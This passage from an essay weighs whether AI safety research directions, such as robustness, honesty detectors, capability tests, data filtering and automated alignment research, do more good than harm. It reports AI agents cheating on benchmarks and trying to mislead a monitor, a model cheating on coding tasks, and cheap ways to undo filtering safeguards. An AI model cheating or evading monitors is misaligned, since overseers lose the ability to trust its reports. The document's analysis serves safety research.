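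Critics commonly object that the researcher has to decide anyway. Leaving the project undone also affects the future, so they argue that cluelessness can't be a reason for caution and that she should act on her best guess, even if she finds it hard to defend. A defender of cluelessness would agree that she has to act, but would deny that her guess entitles her to call the project beneficial, since a colleague with the same evidence could guess the opposite.

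So far she has at least known what might go wrong. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) deals with people who suspect that there are possibilities they haven't thought of. Hardy could not have assigned a probability to satellite navigation in 1940, because the idea wasn't available to him. Anthony DiGiovanni's *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) argues that this kind of ignorance is so severe that someone who cares equally about everyone, including people in the far future, has no grounds for thinking any strategy better than another.

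This is a direct problem for expected benefit, which is the sum of p(s) × Δ(s) over all scenarios. If some scenarios are missing from the list, the sum is incomplete. One could add an entry for "everything else". Suppose this entry has a probability of 10%, and the project's average benefit in the listed scenarios is 1 unit. The project then has a positive expected benefit as long as its average effect in the unlisted scenarios is better than −9. For a vaccine, that is probably reassuring. But for research that might affect the survival of humanity, effects much larger than 9 are easy to imagine in both directions, and it is hard to see how one would estimate their average.

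Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, suggests that when evidence can't settle a choice, we should ask which mistake would be worse. Abandoning an alignment programme that would have worked delays the benefits of AGI, while relying on one that unexpectedly fails could cause a permanent catastrophe. Worley therefore prefers programmes that need fewer risky assumptions. For example, developers shouldn't build an AI on the assumption that there are objective moral truths. If there aren't any, the AI might adopt a false one, such as the Golden Rule, and apply it against people's wishes. Worley imagines Alice, who wants to be the only person eating cake, and Bob, who wants to be the only one eating pie. Because Alice wants other people not to eat cake, the AI concludes that she doesn't want any herself, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie.

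This rule makes sense if AGI can be delayed. If a rival company is about to release a system with a 30% chance of disaster, abandoning a method that would have cut the chance to 10% is no longer the less harmful mistake. The rule also covers only whether alignment will work, so it doesn't help someone who worries about how people will use alignment once it works.

### Is some research "unambiguously good in expectation"?

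Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, thinks people exaggerate this problem. In the discussion of suffering risks where he compared alignment to darts, he and MichaelStJules also discussed whether anyone can know that safety research helps. MichaelStJules said that without strong feedback from the world, researchers' judgements of the tradeoffs could easily be arbitrary or self-serving. Byrnes replied that a lot of safety research was "unambiguously good in expectation".

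Byrnes asked MichaelStJules to imagine two equally skilled teams who get the rules of a complicated board game an hour before they play. One team studies the rules and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The planners have no feedback either, and some of their ideas may backfire, but Byrnes would bet on them. In the same way, he thinks research on the dangers of AGI only has to be better than not thinking about them in advance.

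The analogy supports his claim that untested planning can be useful. But teams in a game keep their plans private, whereas safety researchers usually publish theirs, so a reckless developer can use them too. Teams also agree on what counts as winning, while people who fear extinction most may want a different result from people who fear suffering most.

Byrnes also gave the more specific example of a cosmic ray or a programmer's slip reversing the sign of an AI's goal, and suggested that it is surely better for someone to study this risk than for nobody to. MichaelStJules agreed that such work was mostly harmless if the researcher kept it private, but he did not think that made it good. Publishing it could draw attention away from other priorities or encourage people to cooperate, and he couldn't say which. He had found it useful to learn about sign errors himself, but the main effect had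 been to make him more clueless about nearly every other project, and he was now looking for combinations of projects in which one might offset the risks of another.

He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had written that whenever he investigated an AI-related project's long-run effects, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he mostly ended up funding things like the training of new researchers. Byrnes thought this was a point about policy work, which was Muehlhauser's speciality, and said he wouldn't be surprised if policy projects were riskier than technical ones.

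Byrnes thought we are clueless about whether a project would do more good than harm only when there is a strong case on each side. A firefighter doesn't stop hosing a burning wall because wetting it might have unknown consequences. Similarly, if a project clearly reduces a serious danger and the only objection is that the world is complicated, Byrnes would go ahead. He would abandon it only if someone described a harm that was as specific and as likely as the benefit, and he thought researchers had a duty to look hard for such a harm.

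MichaelStJules answered that he did have specific harms in mind. For instance, work that prevents extinction may make some kinds of suffering more likely, and he saw no defensible way to put a single probability on each. He wouldn't ignore a harm just because it was indirect, although he conceded that long chains of cause and effect are fragile and may deserve less weight. He asked of each project whether a reasonable person could disagree that it was good, and he assumed that one could until someone had worked through the details.

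Along with the firefighter example, Byrnes had proposed dividing safety publications into two groups: those that are good on some plausible views and harmless on all the others, and those that are good on some plausible views and bad on others. Publications in the second group need weighing case by case, although researchers might move some of them into the first by changing what they publish. The first group comes very close to robust benefit, except that a publication may have no effect in some scenarios. Byrnes believed that most technical safety work belonged in the first group and suspected that MichaelStJules would put nearly all of it in the second. MichaelStJules agreed that this was the crux.

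Byrnes is right only if most projects resemble the firefighter's hose, with a direct benefit and no comparably strong path to harm. MichaelStJules's argument requires that the paths to harm remain specific and serious after careful study, and that settling the matter with a best guess is a mistake. His test is also very strict. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether it is good to stop doing safety research, so failing the test does not show that anyone should drop a project.

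Neither of them counted how much of the field's research falls into each group. RLHF belongs in the second group, because its critics have described specific ways it does harm. Interpretability probably belongs there too. A study of sign errors is much more likely to belong in the first group, because it is hard to think of anyone who would want an AI that pursues the opposite of its intended goal.

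## What tests should a research direction have to pass?

Byrnes and MichaelStJules could settle part of their disagreement by checking real projects for a serious path to harm. They would first have to agree on what to ask about each project. The field has no standard list of questions, but the concerns people have raised about safety research fit into six.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Origin |
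|---|---|---|
| Does the work improve safety at fixed capability? | Safety and general ability scores for the same model, with and without the method | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| Would companies do it anyway? | What companies already pay for, and how soon they would get the same result | Guest and colleagues |
| Does it still help if it half succeeds? | What developers would do with a method that works only partly | Synthesis of the dangerous valley and near-miss arguments |
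| Does it help if the user is hostile? | A serious attempt to use the method as a dictator, thief or criminal would | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, and the bad principal problem |
| Can a bad result be withdrawn? | Who would hold the result, and whether anyone could take it back | Synthesis, extending advice from Guest and colleagues about releasing AI systems |
| Does it help under rival views of timelines and values? | Separate assessments by people who hold those views | Synthesis of several disputes |

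The three questions marked as a synthesis are tests adapted from arguments that people made for other purposes. "Timelines" are estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. A hostile user may be a customer, the developer, or a government that controls the developer.

Knowing what companies tend to neglect helps in judging what they would do anyway. Guest and colleagues point out that usefulness is easier to see than safety from rare disasters. Customers complain about a bad answer the same day, but nobody notices a catastrophe that didn't happen. The researchers therefore expect companies to underinvest in preventing catastrophes, especially when rivals are close behind.

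A research result is harder to withdraw than a product, because a developer can switch off its own model but can't make other people forget the method behind it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even if one AGI stays safely aligned, someone could use the same techniques to align a second one with malicious goals.

The value of safety progress now depends partly on views about timelines. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that people have less reason to value it if they expect alignment research to become easier once there are more advanced systems to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour starting early, and cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. That figure is weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft, because AI developers replace their systems much more often.

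A project that passes all six tests has a good claim to robust benefit, at least in the scenarios its assessors thought of. But if funders required every project to pass all six, they could reject many good ones. If each test wrongly fails a good project one time in ten, and the errors are independent, a good project has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing them all. Unless the potential harm is catastrophic, it makes more sense to treat a failed test as a reason to change the project or look more closely.

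### How have people assessed AI research so far?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might help humanity survive powerful AI. For each one, they described a way it could help, some existing work to build on, and possible harmful side effects. They included directions that could do harm, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document".

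Transparency research, which includes interpretability, could produce tools that help developers find out whether a system is dangerous before they release it. But engineers could also use those tools to build much more complex systems than they could otherwise manage. If the tools then stopped working on the most powerful systems, people would have reached a dangerous stage sooner and without the protection they were counting on.

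Critch and Krueger worried about publishing too many of the checks used in formal verification. Developers who can run every check while they build a system will fix the faults that the checks detect and may miss the rest, much as students who have seen the exam can pass without knowing the subject.

Both assessments identify a specific path to harm, as Byrnes asked critics to do. Neither estimates how likely the harm is or how it compares with the benefit. Critch and Krueger considered another case, a theory of how people and machines make decisions with limited computing power, and said it was unclear whether progress would raise or lower the risk to humanity. They called their method "highly rudimentary".

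Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a form with 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. Eight concern the effect on advanced AI, such as which dangers the work reduces and whether the results depend on fragile assumptions. Six concern the balance between safety and capability. In one of these, researchers argue against themselves by describing how the work could hasten general capabilities or catastrophic risks. The last question is for any other doubts.

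Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the form for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more reliable by training it on pictures altered to fool it. This lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training more expensive, so it easily passes the test of improving safety at fixed capability. But the form also has a box for methods that sacrifice performance, because companies may refuse to use them unless the law requires it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked that box and noted that most real image classifiers didn't use adversarial training. A method can therefore pass the capability test and still do little good.

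The same form shows a weakness of self-assessment. Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned that other researchers had found adversarial training could improve language models, but they left the boxes for capability gains empty, partly because the improvement was "not part of this work". That is a fair way to describe one paper, but an assessment of a research direction has to count what other people do with the idea.

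They also warn against requiring every project to directly prevent a particular disaster. Research can help indirectly, by making safety features cheaper or changing what engineers consider normal practice. The warning is reasonable, but indirect benefits are easy to claim and hard to check, so a reviewer should ask for evidence of both indirect benefits and indirect harms.

Guest and colleagues suggest three questions for funders. How much would the project reduce the risks of accidents and misuse? How much would it increase them, through any of the four problems they describe or in some other way? And can anyone reduce those increases? They want applicants to explain their answers in detail and outside experts to challenge the explanations. Outside review doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Some of Guest and colleagues' own reviewers disagreed with their examples of research that they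 thought reduced risk much more than it increased usefulness.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung proposed in 2025 that every technical paper on alignment should say whether its method makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. If it does, the work wouldn't automatically have to stop. Ball and Hackemann add that alignment matters more as AI systems act with less human oversight, so a method that seems too open to misuse today might be worth having later.

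### What can AI researchers learn from biology?

Biologists have much more experience reviewing research for dual use. Their best-known case is an Australian experiment that Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues published in 2001. The team wanted to control pest mice by making them infertile with a treatment carried by the mousepox virus, which is harmless to people. They added a gene for interleukin-4, a substance that helps regulate the immune system, to the virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had recently been vaccinated against it.

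The danger was that someone might make the same change to smallpox, a related virus that kills people. A reviewer who asked beforehand how a hostile user could exploit a mouse contraceptive would probably have missed this. Neither the virus nor the purpose seemed threatening, so reviewers had to assess the work again once the results were in.

A 2004 report by a US National Research Council committee, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories in the American government's latest policy appeared in that report. GOF, or gain of function, means giving an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

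The new policy, dated July 20, 2026, replaces 2024 rules that relied mainly on lists of dangerous organisms. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy can apply to any biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, such as weakening vaccine protection, and could seriously harm society. The policy bans federal funding for research that meets this definition, but research that might meet it can still get funding after review by the institution, the government and an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

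A rule based on outcomes is better suited to surprises like mousepox, because it covers what an experiment produces as well as what the researchers intended. Wain-Hobson supports the policy partly because no list could cover everything biologists might discover. But researchers can't easily tell in advance whether such a rule applies to them.

Critics make this point in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and they remain paused. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that the tuberculosis projects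 are among the most dangerous.

Government agencies have up to 120 days to explain how they will apply the policy, so the practical rules may not be clear until November 2026. Even then, the downsides of review will be easier to count than the benefits, because scientists can name the tuberculosis projects that stopped but can't identify the people a prevented accident would have killed.

Reviewers of AI research would face a harder version of the same problem. A biology reviewer can ask a fairly precise question, such as whether a virus spreads more easily. A ban on research that makes AI more useful to a bad principal would stop the alignment field, because nearly all alignment research does this. A narrower rule might cover only methods that remove safeguards, but it would miss methods like RLHF, whose harmful uses are the same as their ordinary ones.

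### Do impact statements work?

Computer scientists have mostly relied on researchers to describe the consequences of their own work. In a 2018 proposal that Critch and Krueger quote, a group of computer scientists compared their field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but never about their side effects. The group wanted reviewers to require every paper to consider both its good and bad effects on society.

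In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of broader impact. The next year it replaced the requirement with a checklist. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of the statements and found that they differed in how specific they were and how they dealt with uncertainty. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the conference's papers and concluded that authors need clearer guidance, better incentives and more open discussion.

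Authors have an incentive to be vague about harms. An author who describes a serious danger gets no reward for it and may fear that reviewers will reject the paper, while a vague sentence about possible misuse carries no such risk. These studies examined only what authors wrote, so they can't show whether the predictions came true or whether writing them changed anyone's research.

A checklist is quicker to complete, but its value depends on the wording of the questions. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which proposes a change to the way developers train models on preferences, answers one such checklist. One question is how the authors will prevent misuse of any high-risk models or data they release. The paper answers "N/A" because it releases neither. That is correct, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are worried about the misuse of alignment methods, which the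 question doesn't cover. One paper doesn't show how common this gap is, but it does show why a dual-use assessment would need to include a question about the method itself.

### Who should see a dangerous result?

Guest and colleagues suggested that government AI safety institutes could pass dual-use findings between trusted groups, so that researchers needn't publish them. But they think restricted sharing will often be a mistake, because it reduces scrutiny.

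Sharing a safety method with only a few experts, instead of publishing it, could make a serious mistake more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people would read the published method closely, each with a 0.5% chance of noticing the mistake. The chance that at least one of them notices is over 99%. If the researchers instead share the method with 20 experts who each have a 5% chance, it is only 64%. The experts would miss the mistake more than a third of the time, and developers might then rely on a method that doesn't work.

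Restricted sharing also needs someone to run it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the methods. But officials had no ready system for giving those details to the scientists who needed them, and in 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions of the papers. The journals then published both in full. AI researchers who want to share results selectively would need to set up such a system before they have a dangerous result.

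Secrecy can sometimes improve scrutiny. Critch and Krueger recommend that for the most dangerous systems, reviewers always keep some safety checks hidden from the developers and use them only to decide whether to release the system. Trusted outsiders can still examine the checks for mistakes. The case for hiding these checks is much stronger than the case for hiding a training method, because keeping a check from developers is what keeps it useful.

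### Testing a lie detector for AI

Suppose a team wants to build a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to flag outputs that the model internally represents as false. The project is invented but resembles real work on interpretability and honesty.

The detector should be able to improve safety at fixed capability, because it doesn't change the model. The team must check that it detects dishonesty and not just mistakes. They could test that it doesn't raise an alarm for sincere errors but does for true statements that the model believes are false. If it simply flags false statements, it is a fact-checker, which mostly improves accuracy. They would also have to retest it if a developer started using the alarms to train models, since the training might make a model more honest or teach it to lie without setting off the alarm.

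Companies would probably build part of the detector anyway. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent legal cases, so a public funder adds little by supporting that use. A company has less commercial reason to find out whether its model is deceiving the company's safety testers. The funder could pay for that work alone, but would have to guess how many years sooner the funding would make it happen.

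A detector that catches only half of the dangerous models is more troublesome. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models would dangerously deceive their developers, and the detector catches 5 of them with no false alarms. A reckless developer who would have released all 100 now releases 95, which cuts the number of dangerous releases from 10 to 5. A cautious developer who would have released none may now trust the detector and release the same 95, which raises the number from 0 to 5. If the two kinds of developer build equally many models, the detector reduces dangerous releases only when more than half of developers are reckless. It also lets the cautious developer release 90 harmless models, which may be worth a great deal.

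The deceptive models that a detector misses may also be the worst ones. Critch and Krueger raised this concern about a related direction, in which AI systems report how confident they are. It might be much harder to get reliable safety reports from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. A detector that catches half of the deceptive models today could miss nearly all of those built later, and tests on current models can't rule this out.

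A hostile user could benefit from the detector too. A dictator might hesitate to let an AI run his secret police if he suspected it of protecting dissidents. With the detector, he could check whether the AI was lying to him, so the project isn't harmless in every use. How much this matters depends on whether he could get the detector and whether he would have used the AI without it.

The team can limit this harm by running the detector on its own computers for approved auditors and revoking access for anyone who misuses it. It can also keep one version secret from developers, so that nobody trains a model to evade it. Neither precaution will work for long once the team publishes the full method. But if it publishes nothing, few people will be able to find out whether the detector misses the most dangerous lies.

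People will judge a research direction differently depending on when they expect powerful AI and which risks they fear most. Someone who expects it within two years will want a deception detector that works on current models, even if it soon becomes obsolete. Someone who expects it in thirty years may prefer to study what it means for a model to believe something. Those who mainly fear an AI takeover will see a clear benefit in catching deceptive models, while those who mainly fear dictators will worry about who gets the detector.

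The team can measure how often the detector misses a lie and decide who gets access, but it can't measure how many developers are reckless or what a dictator would do without the detector. So two reviewers could accept all the same test results and still disagree about whether to fund the project.

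## Which work on AI models comes closest to a clear benefit?

Published rankings of safety work differ widely. In 2020 Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave only 1 out of 10 to research that keeps AI systems reliable when conditions change. Hendrycks later co-wrote a list of safety problems that gives its highest rating for importance to a related field, which keeps systems reliable when someone tries to fool them.

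The rankings differ mainly because they use different criteria. Hendrycks's list covers problems that researchers can work on without making AI more capable in general. Critch considered what companies and governments would do with the results. He expected companies to pay for reliability themselves, since they can't sell unreliable products, and preferred work that would help governments make demands on companies. A company can resist a rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply, which is harder once researchers have published a method. Partly for this reason, he gave interpretability 8 out of 10 and gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision.

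Critch and Hendrycks are both wary of research on learning what people prefer, which is the basis of RLHF. Critch gave it 1 out of 10 because he thought it would mostly help companies sell things, and Hendrycks leaves it off his list because people prefer smarter models. Rankings can also go out of date. In 2020 Critch called interpretability a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move", though he expected companies to use it to speed up their products. By 2024 he was using it as an example of dual use.

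### Robustness and anomaly detection

A robust AI system keeps working when someone designs an input to fool it. Robustness protects against criminals, and it also helps when training AI. In RLHF, one AI learns from the scores that another gives it, and it will exploit any weakness in the scoring. If the scoring system is hard to fool, the AI in training has to do what the scores are meant to reward in order to score highly.

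Anomaly detection is meant to catch the failures that still get through. A detector compares each input or action with what is normal and passes anything unusual to a person or a cautious fallback, much as the rainwater tank switched to its backup pump. Most methods add an anomaly score to a finished model, so they don't make the model more capable.

The evidence that robustness doesn't add to capability is stronger for images, where adversarial training even reduces accuracy somewhat, than for text. According to Hendrycks's list, text models gain little general skill from training on computer-generated attacks but seem to gain some from tricky examples written by people. One defender of the field said that if robustness research ever became the best way to improve accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should work on something else. That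 is sensible, but it requires someone to keep measuring how much robustness research improves accuracy.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten common failures in small language models. Two of these failures, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in a document, concern robustness. Each method's score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. For example, a method that takes a model from 60% safe to 90% safe closes three-quarters of the gap. Anthropic, the company behind the study, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

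Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A method that made the model more capable would still pass this check, so the check doesn't establish differential benefit.

Critch's survey contains a good argument for reliability, although he made it about a different field. Suppose people will run some AI operation a million times, and any run could cause a disaster. To have even a 55% chance of avoiding disaster altogether, each run has to be about 99.99994% safe. No ordinary product needs to be that reliable, so companies may stop long before they reach that level.

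The main argument against calling robustness a clear benefit is that robust products spread faster. A company that worries about hidden instructions won't let an AI agent read its email and pay its bills. If training fixes most of the problem, the company may let the agent do both, and the remaining failures will do more damage.

Another problem with anomaly detection is false alarms. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 are real. The people checking them may soon stop paying attention. Hendrycks also lists the criticism that anomaly detection makes totalitarian rule more feasible, since a detector of unusual behaviour can be used to monitor citizens.

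### Honesty and calibration

A model's calibration is easy to improve without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in certain answers but gets only 70% of them right. Its developer can make it report 70% instead. The answers stay the same, and so does their accuracy, but users now know to check them. Hendrycks's list compares a model's reported confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators who can't trust a dial may ignore it and miss the warning when something goes wrong.

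Honesty is harder to measure, because researchers have to find out what a model believes before they can tell whether it is lying. They can ask it neutral questions, as MASK does, or look for signs of its beliefs in its internal activity.

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, including deception, which they defined as a model saying something under pressure that it privately knows to be false. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and made the small model more honest in simulated conversations, which the agents had not trained it for. The experiment doesn't show whether the same training would work on a much more capable system that was planning to deceive its developers.

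There is a strong case that research on making AI models honest is beneficial, because a dishonest model can hide its other faults, and the MASK results suggest that companies won't make models honest just by making them bigger.

Critch objects that truthful AI will answer the questions of someone building a dangerous system. This objection is weaker against honesty, because a model can refuse to answer without lying. But if the model does agree to help a criminal, honesty and calibration make it a better assistant, because the criminal can find out which parts of the plan are likely to fail.

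Companies will pay for some of this work anyway. A lie detector might also uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, which could help developers improve the model's performance. To avoid this, Hendrycks's list suggests studying how the model represents truth in general, without using the detector to extract particular facts.

A more troubling possibility on the list is that an AI could seek power without knowing it. If developers keep only the models that are both powerful and honest, they may select ones that tend to gain power but are unaware of this tendency. Such a model would deny seeking power and pass a lie detector.

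### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test whether a model could help with serious crimes, such as attacks on computer networks. They often switch off its safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. If the model exceeds a limit set in advance, the developer is supposed to add protections or restrict access.

An assessment can change a decision even if it is inconclusive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons such as bioweapons. OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

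Testing doesn't have to make a model more capable, and a company has little commercial reason to look for a result that would delay its product. This makes testing a good use of public money, as long as the company or someone else will act on the results, by stopping the release or preparing for the danger.

A model may also cheat on a capability test, so a high score may not reflect a dangerous skill. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

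Tests could also do harm. A cybersecurity test prompts a model to attack something, and if the testers haven't isolated the model properly, it could break into real computers whose owners never agreed to take part. Ordinary customers might never have triggered this behaviour, though it is arguably better to discover it during a test than after release.

Whether a test is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to prevent something worse. To use invented figures, suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing a break-in that does 50 units of harm, so its expected harm is 5 units. If the test could prevent a release that would do 1,000 units of harm, it is worth running when its chance of preventing that release is above 0.5%. Better isolation lowers the test's expected harm, but the most capable models most need testing and are also the hardest to contain.

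### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once other people have its weights. Data filtering removes text about subjects such as biological weapons before training, so that the model never learns about them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They began with a list of terms from biology papers that could be relevant to weapons. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need checking. One version of the filter used a small AI classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. A stricter version removed all of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

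The filtered models did much worse on questions about these topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, because removing whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The filtered models did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but had no noticeable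 loss in other subjects, including biology.

These results are impressive, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text and some technical skill could undo O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard for less than $100 by training the model further.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% as much from the increase in size, but 99% as much on other proteins. Retraining the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time. The protection was also uneven. One family of viruses accounted for most of the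 loss in performance, while some others showed almost no loss.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 steps of ordinary training they used one step to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. With about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This twentyfold advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may continue to grow with model size. The method also made the model slightly worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. The barrier to relearning is still low, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

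Even a low barrier will stop some people, such as those who don't know how to retrain a model or can't find the right data. Filtering also can't easily backfire by making AI more capable, because its purpose is to keep knowledge out of a model.

Filtering can still do harm in other ways. A company might publish a model's weights because it trusts the filter, and it couldn't take them back if someone restored the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by searching. None of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with access to such information. Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it for protection, such as vaccine designers who want to predict how a virus will change.

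Better filtering would also make it easier for censors to carry out the deepest kind of censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe. A government could cut every mention of a massacre from the training data while leaving the rest of the country's history in place, and the resulting model would have nothing about it for a jailbreak to reveal.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

If AI could do alignment research, safety work might keep up with AI that improves itself. Chen and colleagues tried this on failures that researchers already know how to measure, including flattery, social bias and leaks of private information. Their process had five steps:

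1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research on a failure.
2. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. Each agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
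5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The overall score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which favors methods that improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero.

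For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

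This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers each had to submit an idea without seeing how well it worked, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 scored methods. Luck would also inflate the top score. If 150 methods were equally good but random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They also found that agents did no better when starting from a human idea, which suggests that the agents didn't need such guidance for this kind of task.

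In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker AI could help align a stronger one, although the score covers only the ten failures, and Anthropic's own training had to deal with many others.

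The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to mislead the monitor. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to write down their plans, and it warns that future models might not.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the agents never cheat deliberately. The hardest parts of the research have no reliable score. For example, someone has to judge whether the results of an honesty test on today's models are evidence about a much more capable one. An AI trained to produce research that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

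They also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if copies of the same AI designed all the tests, they may share a blind spot. If there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot defeats every test, the real risk is about 5,000 times higher, even if each test's results are accurately reported.

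The same skill can also automate capabilities research. An agent that proposes a training method, tests it and tries again can improve a coding score as easily as an honesty score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to developing their successors. This partly answers the objection, because a tool built for alignment may do little to speed up capabilities research that companies are already automating.

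But automation may help capabilities more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities are usually easier to measure, so researchers quickly learn what works. Suppose capabilities and alignment each need ten more years of work, and AI makes measurable work five times faster. If all the capabilities work is measurable, it takes two years. If only half the alignment work is measurable, that half takes one year and the rest still takes five, so alignment takes six years instead of ten but finishes four years after capabilities.

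A bad principal could use the agents too. A dictator, for example, could replace the honesty benchmark with a test of loyalty to himself and let the agents run for a weekend.

### Which claims can the candidates support?

None of the five is harmless in every use. None has robust benefit either, because each could make things worse in at least one plausible scenario. They differ more on the two weaker claims.

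| Candidate | Differential benefit | Expected benefit | A scenario that refutes robust benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and anomaly detection | Well supported for images, less so for text | Plausible where failures would be catastrophic | Companies give a more reliable agent dangerous access too soon |
| Honesty and calibration | Well supported for calibration, promising for honesty | Likely, if the methods work on more capable models | Developers trust a model that passes the tests but is still dangerous |
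| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Likely, since testing need not change the model | Likely, if people act on the results and can contain the model | A model breaks out and nobody acts on the results |
| Data filtering | Well supported, since the model loses unwanted knowledge and little else | Modest, because relearning is cheap | A company publishes weights that it would otherwise have kept private |
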